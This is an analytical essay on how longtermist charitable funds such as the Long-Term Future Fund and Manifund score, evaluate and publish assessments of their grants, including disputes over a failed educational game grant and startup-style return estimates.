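Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund voted on grants using a scale from −5 to +5. A grant needed an average of 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 after that. When a reader asked whether zero had a particular meaning, one manager answered that in principle a zero was equivalent to burning the money, and a negative score meant the project would do harm even if it cost nothing.

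In practice, managers used the scale differently. The same manager usually gave a mildly harmful project a low but positive score, so that a colleague who felt more strongly could outvote him. Another gave such projects a negative score and offered to change or delete the vote if others disagreed. If one colleague gives a project 5 and a second manager, who thinks it slightly harmful, gives it 1, the average is 3.0 and the project clears a bar of 2.9. If the second manager holds the same opinion but votes −1, the average is 2.0 and the project fails. The managers had briefly tried giving some votes more weight than others, but had dropped the idea.

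Nobody at the fund has said whether a grant that scores 4 does twice as much good per dollar as one that scores 2, or ten times as much. So when the funding bar rose from 2.0 to 2.9, donors could tell that the fund had become more selective, but not how much better its weakest grants had become.

The fund's closure ends this way of voting. Its managers plan to distribute about $2.8 million of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka started in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund explained that evaluators there rank projects by priority, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how closely. These rankings also don't include estimates of what any project will achieve.

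### Invented grants

In August 2023, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who ran the fund, tried to show donors what their money would buy without identifying any applicant. Parikh ranked the past six months' applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. He could then see which applications the fund could pay for if it raised $100,000, $1 million or more over six months. He and Zhang drew applications at random from each funding level, and Zhang altered and combined them to create fictional ones.

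| Money raised over six months | Bar | Grants the fund might add at that level |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | A senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution for four months ($40,000); a theoretical computer scientist looking for new ways in which AI models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | A consultant to advise a think tank on a new existential risk division ($50,000); a year of research into the inner workings of AI models ($120,000) |
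| $5 million | 2.5 | A Spanish translation of a series of blog posts ($15,000); nine months' work by a recent graduate with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A workshop on project management ($10,000); a year in a new research area for someone whose earlier grant had brought no substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | A master's degree in conflict and security ($75,000); travel to present a paper that the managers didn't think had much impact ($2,000) |

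Zhang and Parikh wanted donors to see the marginal grants, because some assume they are paying for a charity's average or best work. Someone who gave to the fund in 2023, when the bar was 2.9, was paying for grants between the second and third rows of the list, which a description of the fund's best grants would not have shown. One reader who had been wondering whether to give elsewhere decided to keep donating because of this and other recent posts.

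The examples still leave the donor to guess how large the differences are. Open Philanthropy was then adding $2 to every dollar given to the fund. If that $2 would otherwise have done nothing, a donor should prefer another charity only if its next dollar does more than three times as much good as the fund's. If the $2 would have done just as much good elsewhere, the other charity only has to be better than the fund. Zhang and Parikh described this range themselves, but a donor who reads that the next grant is a $15,000 Spanish translation can't tell whether another charity is twice or four times as good.

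One commenter suggested making each application's chance of being drawn proportional to its cost. Every application in a group had the same chance, although the fund's grants ran from about $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th. Large grants take most of the money, so a few picks made with equal chances can mislead a donor about where a typical dollar goes. Zhang and Parikh's side accepted the point. The commenter also asked what fraction of the fund's grants in each area had succeeded. A manager answered another part of the comment but gave no fraction.

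The Long-Term Future Fund later published two lists of applications close to its funding bar. The first, in November 2023, described ten that it had narrowly rejected, from $7,000 for research on how AI models learn social norms to $130,000 for a year of independent research. Each description drew on one to three real applications. The second list, a year later, had nine grants worth $566,000 in total. It mixed narrow acceptances with narrow rejections, and a reader complained that nothing showed which were which. The two groups may differ little, since applications just above and just below a bar should look alike, but a donor who disagrees with the fund's taste would learn most from the rejections.

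Donors can use the invented examples to judge whether they share the managers' taste. In 2024, for instance, the fund was hesitating over $175,000 for three years of doctoral work on predicting AI systems' behaviour, and donors can ask themselves whether they would hesitate too. The details of the applicants are less reliable, because the fund has fictionalised them. One entry from 2024, a project to build an AI safety community in Southeast Asia, has 250 active members, an 85% satisfaction rate and a 45% conversion rate from first contact to lasting involvement, but nobody outside the fund can tell which of these figures are true of a real project.

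More importantly, nobody can check in two years how a fictional grantee did. Sempere could score the 2018 and 2019 grants because the fund had published names, amounts and reasons. Zhang and Parikh also warned that the applicant's quality and fit with the project weigh heavily in real decisions, and a blended example removes both.

### The game that never appeared

In July 2022, the fund gave $100,000 to the company Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game that would explain the stop button problem to the public and to people working in science and engineering. The problem is that an AI system pursuing a goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off.

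Nearly two years later, *Review of Past Grants* found no mention of the game anywhere except on the fund's own page. The company had released one game, a city-building simulator called NewCity, in 2020, but had since abandoned it and made the source code public. Robert Miles had already explained the stop button problem in two videos in 2017. The review calculated that $100,000 could have saved the lives of 20 to 30 children ($3,300 to $5,000 each) or paid for cataract surgery for around 4,000 people ($25 each).

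Habryka replied that he had been the primary evaluator, and that the developer seemed to have done little with the money, which made the grant "bad in-retrospect". He probably wouldn't make it again, because it had produced so little and because less funding was now available. In mid-2022, funding was abundant, partly thanks to the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November, and good projects were hard to find. But he defended the original decision. Most young companies fail, he wrote, and he had himself wasted years of engineering time on projects, though his successes later made up for it. At market salaries, $100,000 buys only two to five months of a competent software engineer's work. At Gooen's estimate of $200,000 to $300,000 a year for a good developer, it buys four to six months.

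Habryka wrote that analysis to GiveWell's standards does not exist for the long-term future, that anyone who claims to offer it is lying, and that donors who want it should give to global health instead. He added that he wouldn't recommend switching to global health, because the donors' expected impact would probably be several orders of magnitude smaller.

That last remark is itself an estimate of cost-effectiveness, and a high one. If the fund's average grant does a hundred times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities, $100,000 does as much good as saving 2,000 to 3,000 lives. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, a grant of that size would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about one in 3 or 4 million. Habryka may be right, and he doesn't need proof to hold a rough belief. But by his own account, no analysis could show a donor that the factor is a hundred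 rather than one.

Another manager guessed that GiveWell did at least a hundred times as much work per grant as the fund, in line with the difference in average grant size, which was over $5 million at GiveWell and around $40,000 at the fund. He said donors who wanted more rigour could give to established organisations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but warned that these were still much more speculative than GiveWell's recommendations.

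Defenders of the grant objected that the fund could not have bought malaria nets, because its donors had given for a different purpose. Others answered that large funders regularly choose between the fund and health charities, so the comparison applies to them. The question is then whether the game was worth more than about 25 lives, which means lowering the risk of extinction by one in 320 million if only people now alive count. One participant, who thought the grant had probably been below the fund's own bar, argued that this was the whole disagreement, and that the critic either had a different figure for how much risk reduction outweighs 25 lives or expected less from the game.

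The critic rejected that framing, arguing that with probabilities this small, nobody knows whether the effect is good or bad. A player might learn about the stop button problem, take up AI safety and help to solve it. Or people might hear that a charitable movement pays software salaries for video games, and stop listening to it about AI. Both stories are easy to tell, and an estimate that includes only the hopeful one will always come out in favour of the grant. He considered the reputational harm foreseeable. A philosopher who disagreed replied that managers have to judge case by case which effect is likelier. Neither put a figure on either effect, which is probably wise, but the argument about expected value can't go any further without one.

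The objection that fits this grant best came from someone who accepted hits-based giving but argued that, while no one can predict whether a game will find an audience, whether it gets made should not be a gamble. An unsuccessful release would have been an ordinary miss, but the lack of any release suggests that the fund may have checked the applicant badly. A manager who answered questions about the terms said that there had been no staged payments, which would have limited the loss. The fund would now probably tie money to agreed results, though negotiating these could double the time an application takes. He was reluctant to claw money back for poor progress without a definition agreed in advance. He believed that the developer had worked the promised hours, and would have thought differently if the developer had not.

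It is harder to judge whether the grant was already a mistake when the fund made it, because the fund hasn't published the grant's score or what Habryka expected at the time. The bar in July 2022 was 2.0, so the grant presumably averaged more than that. The manager who described the terms thought that it would not have cleared the 2024 bar. The exact score would help show whether the managers were lukewarm from the start, as a 2.1 would suggest, or rated the grant highly, say at 4, and it turned out badly.

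The review's author also claimed to have found numerous other cases, many worse, but did not list them. A fund manager asked for the list so he could check it against the fund's internal progress reports. The manager agreed that the fund should publish more evaluations of its past grants. The fund had commissioned some work of that kind, but was unhappy with the results. When the managers announced the fund's closure two years later, they gave no estimate of what its grants had achieved. They attributed the fund's record to the judgement of particular people, so they didn't want a new team to inherit the name.

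### What was the paperclips game worth?

The only figure anyone in the thread offered for a comparable project came from a sceptic of educational games, who noted that more than 450,000 people played Universal Paperclips in its first 11 days. A professor of game design made the game, in which the player is an AI system that turns everything into paperclips, and it conveys the core ideas faithfully. Yet the sceptic knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it, and of no policy or writing that had built on it. The sceptic argued that a typical applicant's game would probably achieve even less than this successful one.

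Habryka disagreed. Several people had told him they first came across AI safety ideas through the game, and he guessed that it had probably been worth more than $100,000. He also guessed, though he wasn't confident, that at least one or two people would mention the game if Open Philanthropy asked about it in its survey of people in the field. Another commenter had played it 6 to 12 months before reading *Superintelligence*, which convinced him to work on AI risk, and thought the game had made the book easier to absorb. A third compared the game to advertising, which companies pay for even though hardly anyone can name an advert that changed their mind. The sceptic replied that people do trace their careers to Robert Miles's videos.

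Habryka's lower limit of $100,000 for the value of Universal Paperclips is plausible, since one extra researcher among its 450,000 players, valued at $125,000, would exceed it. But it does little to justify the Lone Pine grant. If a $100,000 grant has a one in twenty chance of producing another Universal Paperclips and otherwise produces nothing, the original would have to be worth $2 million for the grant to break even. If the original was worth only a little over $100,000, the fund would have had to be nearly certain of matching one of the most successful games on the subject. Habryka may think the game is worth far more than his lower limit, so he could still defend the grant, but only with a much larger figure.

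### Grantees as their own judges

Scott Alexander asks the people he funds to rate their own projects. His programme, ACX Grants, is named after his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and covers science and policy as well as AI. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* gives these ratings a year after funding, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 5 means "about as well as expected". Pedro Silva, who was using computer models to find out which molecules seven natural antibiotics attack, gave his project an 8.

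Here grantees apply Sempere's scale to their own projects. This solves one of his problems, because grantees know what they were hoping for. But those who may apply again have a reason to rate themselves generously, and those whose projects have collapsed are probably less likely to reply.

A grant can also do well in a way that such a scale misses. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, one grantee describes a project on statistics for complicated clinical trials. His team made its method about ten million times more efficient and showed it to drug regulators. After GPT-4 came out, the team switched to AI safety, and he and a colleague went on to work on a paper at Anthropic about how language models compute their answers. The team left its original plan half finished, but for a donor who cares mostly about AI, the switch may be the grant's best result.

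Manifund has also scored its own work, though it scored whole rounds rather than individual grants. In a review of its experiments with impact certificates, which let investors back a project early and sell their stake to a prize-giver if it succeeds, Manifund gave 7 out of 10 to a 2023 round of small forecasting grants that distributed $30,000 among 20 projects. The score mostly reflects that the mechanism worked and has little to do with what the projects achieved.

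### Valuing a grant like a share

Manifund has since published the most ambitious figure any of these funders has put on a single grant. In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors, including Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new group studying how abilities develop inside an AI model during training. It was the group's first funding. Timaeus later joined a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026, that funder's largest AI safety grant so far.

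Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates what Timaeus's first funders would have earned if they had been investing in a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times that amount. At the same multiple, the $143,000 that Timaeus received through Manifund's regranting programme would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole programme had cost. Comparing one success with the entire budget is the right way to test hits-based giving.

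Manifund says it simplified the calculation by treating all donations in one year as a single funding round and by assuming that Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself every year. The calculation also leaves out dilution, which shrinks earlier investors' stakes when a startup sells new shares. Timaeus raised money again in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If it had sold 20% of itself in each of these rounds, the first investors would have kept about half of their original stake.

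| Share of the $160 million credited to Timaeus | Value of the 2023 regrants, as Manifund calculates it | If each later round sold 10% | If each later round sold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8 million | $2.8 million | $2.0 million |
| 20% (Manifund's figure) | $7.6 million | $5.6 million | $3.9 million |
| 50% | $19.1 million | $13.9 million | $9.8 million |

Manifund called its 20% estimate conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. At 50%, the grant repays the programme's $5.2 million even after the later rounds. At 20%, it repays the programme if those rounds were small, and at 10% it does not, whatever their size.

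The larger difficulty is that the 53 is based on funding. A startup's valuation depends on profits that its customers may eventually provide, but Resolution's $160 million is money for it to spend, which is a cost to the field unless its research proves useful. If the research isn't useful, the regrantors will have helped draw that money away from better projects. The 53 therefore measures how well they anticipated Coefficient Giving's decision, which is evidence of quality only to the extent that the decision was good.

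The comparison also gives the regrants full credit for everything that followed, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another backer of AI safety projects, gave Timaeus $455,000 later that autumn. Timaeus would quite possibly have started without Manifund. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, said that the early money let the group start months earlier than it otherwise would have. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025) similarly argued for the grant on the grounds that the regrantors were the first funders, not the largest. A few months of extra work by a good research group may well be worth $143,000, but nobody has published an estimate of that work's value.

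Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), an appeal for donations, lists six successes, with the Timaeus grant first. Manifund chose them with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which it had asked to rank all of its past regrants. It gives a rate of return for two of the six, Timaeus and $335,000 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Manifund puts the Apollo return at about ten times, because it estimates that Apollo raised about $20 million in 2026 after about $2 million from other funders at the start. It calls the case less exciting because its regrantors came in after that first $2 million.

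The other entries on the list give only the amount and what happened next. Joel Becker spent $7,200 on five weeks of work by Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness who would otherwise have been applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million. If the $7,200 was all Long raised that year, Manifund's method would give a return of about 280 times the grant, five times the multiple for Timaeus. That figure reflects the small size of the first payment more than what Eleos has achieved.

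In these calculations, Coefficient Giving is mainly the buyer whose later grants set the price. Someone in the thread about the video game asked what had happened to a coworking space near Harvard that was due to open in the first half of 2023, but nobody there answered. Coefficient Giving had committed $8.9 million to the space, 89 times the cost of the game.

One commenter on the Timaeus calculation suggested turning such returns into actual payments. If a small funder gives a group $50,000 and a large funder later gives it $500,000, the large funder would also repay the small one's $50,000. Small funders now have a reason to avoid projects that Coefficient Giving would support anyway, and repayment would give them a reason to find those projects first. It would also create a public record of which early grants a larger funder thought worth repaying. But that record would measure how well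 small funders predict Coefficient Giving's decisions, so a regrantor's valuable grant would count as a loss if Coefficient Giving never chose to fund the project.

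## Why have so few evaluations been published?

In 2022, an entrant in a contest for criticism of effective altruism wrote that EA Funds had received roughly $50 million, made hundreds of grants and "never published any post-grant assessments". Two years later, the entrant repeated the claim in a comment on *Review of Past Grants* and was almost sure that nothing had appeared since. Another commenter pointed to Sempere's 2021 scores. The entrant hadn't known about them but thought the criticism still held, because the scores covered only about two dozen grants by one fund.

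The correction doesn't change much. Sempere worked for QURI, so EA Funds itself had still published nothing of the kind. The 23 grants Sempere scored are only 2.8% of the LTFF's grants by number and 2.3% by value. Nobody seems to have scored another batch. The later evaluations of video channels and training programmes include a few projects the fund supported, but only because they were well known.

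In 2024, a manager of the fund agreed that it should evaluate more of its past grants in public, and thought this should be a priority for the next half-year. He listed the areas he would cover, including technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity and public communication. No such review seems to have appeared before the managers announced that the fund would close.

### Sparing the grantees

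Sempere kept 21 of his 23 verdicts private. He worried that people who had produced nothing might already feel bad, and that a public verdict would make them feel worse and lead others to treat them poorly. He thought most of them had taken risky bets worth taking. His judgements were also speculative, and a wrong one could do the grantee a lot of harm. He later counted two significant mistakes, so if he had published every verdict, about one grantee in a dozen might have had to correct him in public, as several video makers later did with Abramovitch and Chen.

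One answer is to ask grantees for permission. A 2019 grantee offered it in the comments on Sempere's review, and Matyukhin had given it for the Kocherga entry. But people whose projects failed are less likely to agree, so a review limited to grantees who agree would make a fund look better than it is. Astral Codex Ten's updates have a similar problem because they print the grantees' own words. Many grantees had not replied when Alexander published the updates for the first two groups, although he blamed spam filters for some of the missing replies. Alexander received no three-year update from the antibiotics project, which had rated itself 8 out of 10 after one year.

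Organisations have a weaker claim to privacy than someone living on a six-month grant. The critic of the video game grant chose it partly because the recipient was a company, and Gooen, who disagreed with much of the criticism, praised that choice. The Unjournal similarly evaluates prominent authors' work without asking permission, but asks junior authors first.

A fund can also publish totals without names, as Sempere did in his table. The Transformative AI Fund plans to leave confidential grants out of its public database but include them in the combined figures of its quarterly reports. This protects grantees, but readers have to trust whoever did the scoring. Totals could also cover private grants, which an outsider working from the public list would miss. The manager who wanted more evaluations said he regretted that the LTFF's most notable advocacy grants were private.

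Privacy is a good reason not to publish a list of named failures, but it doesn't explain why the fund never published a table like Sempere's for its later grants.

### What an evaluation would cost

Three people have suggested how much to spend on evaluations. A commenter on *Review of Past Grants* proposed spending 2% of grant money on an outside evaluator. For a fund that grants $1 million a year, that would be $60,000 for three years of grants, and the commenter thought a very competent person could review them in four to six months. Gooen thought 2 to 8% of the LTFF's budget was reasonable, but doubted that funders would like it. In 2021, the head of EA Funds suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that received more than 120 karma (the forum's points for popularity), whatever it concluded.

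The table applies these suggestions to grants averaging $42,000, so $3 million pays for about 71. It assumes each $2,000 review covers 23 grants, as Sempere's did.

| Suggestion | Three years at $1 million a year | Per grant | All $35 million of LTFF grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of grants | $60,000 | $840 | $700,000 |
| 8% of grants | $240,000 | $3,400 | $2.8 million |
| $2,000 per well-received review | $6,200 | $87 | $71,000 |

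Four to six months of full-time work on 71 grants is about 10 to 14 hours per grant. That is two or three times as long as Sempere's group spent on each Open Philanthropy grant, and enough to read the application, interview the grantee and look at the results. The LTFF made 263 grants in the year to March 2023, and evaluating them all at that pace would have taken between one and two people working full-time for a year.

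The $2,000 payment is closer to a prize than a salary. At the hourly rate implied by the 2% proposal, it covers 23 to 34 hours of work, or one to one and a half hours per grant. The payment didn't depend on the verdict because the head of EA Funds wanted to avoid rewarding reviewers for saying what the fund hoped to hear. He admitted that people could game the arrangement, but thought it might be good enough. Karma also measures how much forum readers liked a review, which may have little to do with whether the review was right.

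A much cheaper idea was to email every grantee a form that quoted the goals in their application and asked how far they had achieved them, then audit a random sample of the responses to encourage honest answers. The fund's private progress reports already contained much of the information needed. The 2022 contest entrant doubted that self-assessments could be made trustworthy and preferred outside reviews, even very cursory ones that recorded only whether each project had taken place. Such a review would have caught the missing video game.

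Funders do pay for grant evaluation, but before making the grants, not afterwards. Lightcone Commons, the platform that will distribute part of the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF's) remaining balance, charges funders a 2% evaluator fee. It expects to pay out $15 million to $25 million in its first round, so the fee could raise at most $300,000 to $500,000. According to the LTFF, Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The 2% fee on that $2.8 million contribution would have been $56,000, about what the commenter had proposed spending to review three years of grants.

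Evaluators' time is also scarce, and more money may not fix that. Eevee (2023) asked the Effective Altruism Forum *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, and Gooen answered that people who could do the work well mostly prefer to join Open Philanthropy or work in the field directly. The research director of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, argued that evaluators' time is better spent elsewhere. His global health fund makes grants of $50,000 to $200,000, and he said that reaching GiveWell's level of certainty about each one would mean missing new organisations that need money quickly. The LTFF's average grant was even smaller.

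Evaluations take up grantees' time as well. Animal Charity Evaluators switched from reviewing charities every year to every two years, largely because charities found the yearly reviews too demanding. For someone with a $40,000 grant, a few days of answering questions would be a noticeable share of the project.

### Who was asking for them?

The forum writer Larks published a comparison of AI safety charities every year for many years, ending with the 2021 edition. He stopped because it had become a huge amount of "somewhat painful work" and he couldn't tell how many people it helped. The posts received a lot of karma, but so did posts that took far less effort. When an LTFF manager asked whether any donors had used the comparison, Larks said some had told him they had, sometimes years later, but generally without saying how much it had mattered. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman,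 a co-founder of DeepMind, which Larks learned of long afterwards.

Sempere had guessed that one edition influenced between $100,000 and $1 million in donations. If so, Larks's work was probably worth paying for, but he had no such figure to encourage him. A short annual survey of donors might have helped him decide whether to continue.

Gooen attributed the weak demand to the field's funding structure. GiveWell serves many small donors who can't investigate charities themselves, whereas most longtermist money comes from a few large funders with their own staff. For years these funders had more money than good projects to spend it on, so a ranking would have changed little. He had seen no large funder keen to pay for evaluation. He also said that candid criticism is scarce because people in the field are mostly friendly with one another. Joel Becker, the Manifund regrantor, had taken early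 steps towards an evaluator and said that a lack of funder interest had so far been the obstacle.

Several people with money to spend said they were interested. Austin Chen offered to pay Larks for the editions he hadn't written, and Thomas Larsen, a guest manager at the LTFF, said he would love to fund a longtermist evaluator if he thought it would be done well. These offers came in forum comments, and none committed enough money for someone to leave a job to do the work. Demand from small donors is also hard to see, because fund managers are unlikely to hear from people who decide not to donate. One person in the discussion gave the absence of an evaluator as one of several reasons for not donating to longtermist causes.

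Another commenter, Jason, thought evaluators work best when charities have a track record, do roughly the same thing for several years, and can use more money than they would otherwise get. Longtermist projects mostly don't meet these conditions. He guessed that at least the top fifth of longtermist organisations would be funded anyway. That may hold for established organisations, but it is a weak reason for a fund that makes small, early grants and rejects most applicants not to publish evaluations, because its managers have to choose among the projects about which the least is known.

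### Reviewing the fund instead of its grants

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and recommends where, saves effort by evaluating the people who choose the grants and then relying on their choices. In its 2023 round of reviews, which included the LTFF, it spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended the fund because it had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money, and because Giving What We Can knew of no clearly better option. It also found that the fund should keep more and better records of its reasoning and answer applicants faster. It attributed both problems mainly to a rise in applications that the fund had struggled to keep up with. The summary doesn't name the grants the researchers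 examined or estimate what any of those grants achieved.

The companion report on the other fund in this area gives a better idea of what information a reviewer can get. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, assessed the Emerging Challenges Fund, run by the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy. He had nearly full access to the reasons for several of the fund's grants, but for the rest he saw only what Longview had told donors. He also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations, and only one case in which Longview had seriously considered a project and not funded it. Some key details were hidden to protect confidential information. Experts often disagreed about whether a particular grant was good or harmful.

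Giving What We Can had started the Longview fund and wrote its public communications until partway through the evaluation. It originally planned to ask whether each evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities. Outside reviewers objected that nobody could meet that standard if it was taken literally, so Giving What We Can instead asked whether there was a clearly better alternative. Townsend found no clear reason to prefer either fund, and Giving What We Can split its money for this area equally between them.

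Ten days of work helped direct more than $1 million to the LTFF by July 2026, counting the transfers listed on Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* page and half of the two earlier rounds it describes. Some of that money would probably have reached the LTFF anyway. A review of individual grants could hardly influence as much money per day of work, since even the 2% budget allows over a day per grant.

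The weakness of this approach is that a verdict goes out of date when the team changes. Giving What We Can planned to look at the LTFF again after its 2025 round, but the fund closed first. The Transformative AI Fund has a new team, so Giving What We Can decided its old verdict no longer applies. In 2026 it approached eight possible evaluators and found only one available and ready, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to a review in early 2027, when there should be some grants to review. Giving What We Can expects to hold back at least part of the money it receives from October 2026 until then, so the shortage of evaluations is delaying grants.

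The Unjournal chose to evaluate the research that grants pay for, rather than the grants themselves. It planned to ask each research organisation that had received more than about $300,000 from effective altruist funders to suggest one piece of work, or one per major division for larger organisations. If an organisation didn't suggest anything, The Unjournal would choose the work that seemed most influential. Experts would then assess the work publicly, as they had ALLFED's paper. The Unjournal still planned to evaluate work from other organisations, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

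The plan avoids much of the privacy problem because research is usually public. But it covers mainly economics and quantitative social science, so most technical AI safety research falls outside it. The Unjournal also says that its reviews aren't verdicts on the organisations. If an organisation nominates its best paper, a donor still has to find out what the rest of the money funded.

### Would the numbers change any decisions?

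In the discussion that Eevee started, a commenter called CEvans argued that longtermist work has no concrete feedback loops, so donors can only judge people's track records and reasoning, which in practice means trusting grantmakers. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics early, thought this was much too strong. He said his team can check its progress by, for example, testing whether its methods find known viruses in genetic sequencing data. CEvans replied that such tests may help to compare two projects in the same narrow field, but that connecting them to the risk of catastrophe requires several further guesses, such as how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to come from a known virus and how much an early warning would help.

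Larsen, the guest manager at the LTFF, thought rough numbers were better than none and produced two on the spot. His unit was the microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. He estimated that a project to pass a law on training advanced AI models had a 4% chance of success, and guessed that the law would lower the risk by one percentage point.

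0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms

To evaluate a year of research by the average MATS scholar, he assumed that the field had so far done 3,000 person-years of work and solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that solving the whole problem was half of what humanity needed.

0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.0000017, or about 1.7 microdooms

On these figures, the legislative project is worth about 240 years of research. Larsen called both estimates terrible. He pointed out that the law might create a regulator that companies soon control, in which case its effect could be −5 points instead of +1. If those are the only two possible results, the project does harm on average when the bad one has more than a one-in-six chance. That is a low threshold for a new kind of law, so the 240-year figure isn't a good reason to fund lobbying. But the calculation does show that donors should investigate the chance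 that the law backfires. Larsen thought ten hours of work on each estimate could narrow the uncertainty considerably. CEvans doubted it, and preferred that charities publish their own rough calculations so that donors could see the assumptions behind them.

Evaluations have changed decisions in areas where the numbers are firmer. In 2023, GiveWell searched for errors in its research on its four top charities and found 4 mistakes and 10 areas that needed more work. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (Clark, 2025) reports that GiveWell thought fixing them could redirect $5 million to $40 million of its roughly $325 million in grants for 2024, or between 1.5% and 12%.

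If the same shares applied to a fund that grants $1 million a year, a review would redirect $15,000 to $123,000 a year. At 2% of grants, it would cost $20,000. The review would pay for itself if the redirected money did 16% more good at the upper end of that range, or 2.3 times as much good at the lower end. Sempere's participants thought that grants from the same funder differed by much more than that, so a review could be worthwhile even at the lower end, as long as the evaluator can tell good grants from bad ones. GiveWell could find its mistakes because it had written down its calculations. The LTFF's managers mostly hadn't, so the comparison may overstate the value of evaluation.

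Rough estimates also have a bias that only a later check can reveal. A commenter replying to the research director of Founders Pledge imagined 100 projects, all worth about 10 units, and a funder whose estimates are typically off by 3 units in either direction. If the funder chooses the 16 projects with the highest estimates, those estimates will average more than 14 units, although the projects are no better than the rest. The better a fund's grants look on paper, the more likely it is that estimation error explains some of the difference. Commenters on *Review of Past Grants* wanted a similar safeguard for hits-based giving. One asked funders to label their long shots in advance, so that they couldn't decide afterwards which grants had been expected to fail.

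### Estimates from language models

Language models could make many of these reviews cheaper, and funders and evaluators had begun to use them by 2026. FutureSearch's forecasts and the ranking of Manifund's past regrants both came from AI tools. The forecasts' accuracy can be measured as their questions resolve, but some questions run until the end of 2028. The ranking can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knows the true order.

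Language models can get facts wrong as well as value, even though facts are easier to check. A summary written by a language model in January 2026 for Longterm Wiki's *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)* page gives the fund's total grants since 2017 as $20 million. Seven months later, EA Funds reported a total of just under $35 million, and the fund can't have granted the difference in between. Anyone who used the lower total to calculate the fund's cost per result would underestimate it by about 40%.

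Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* entry states that the LTFF used to be one of the main funders of Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, and later turned down a highly rated application for lack of money. In April 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, checked this claim against one source. One check rated it partly supported and another rated it unverifiable, and the site displays "partial" with a figure of 75%. The right answer was "unverifiable", because the source never mentions the LTFF, according to the model's own note. A person reading the source would probably have noticed that within a minute or two.
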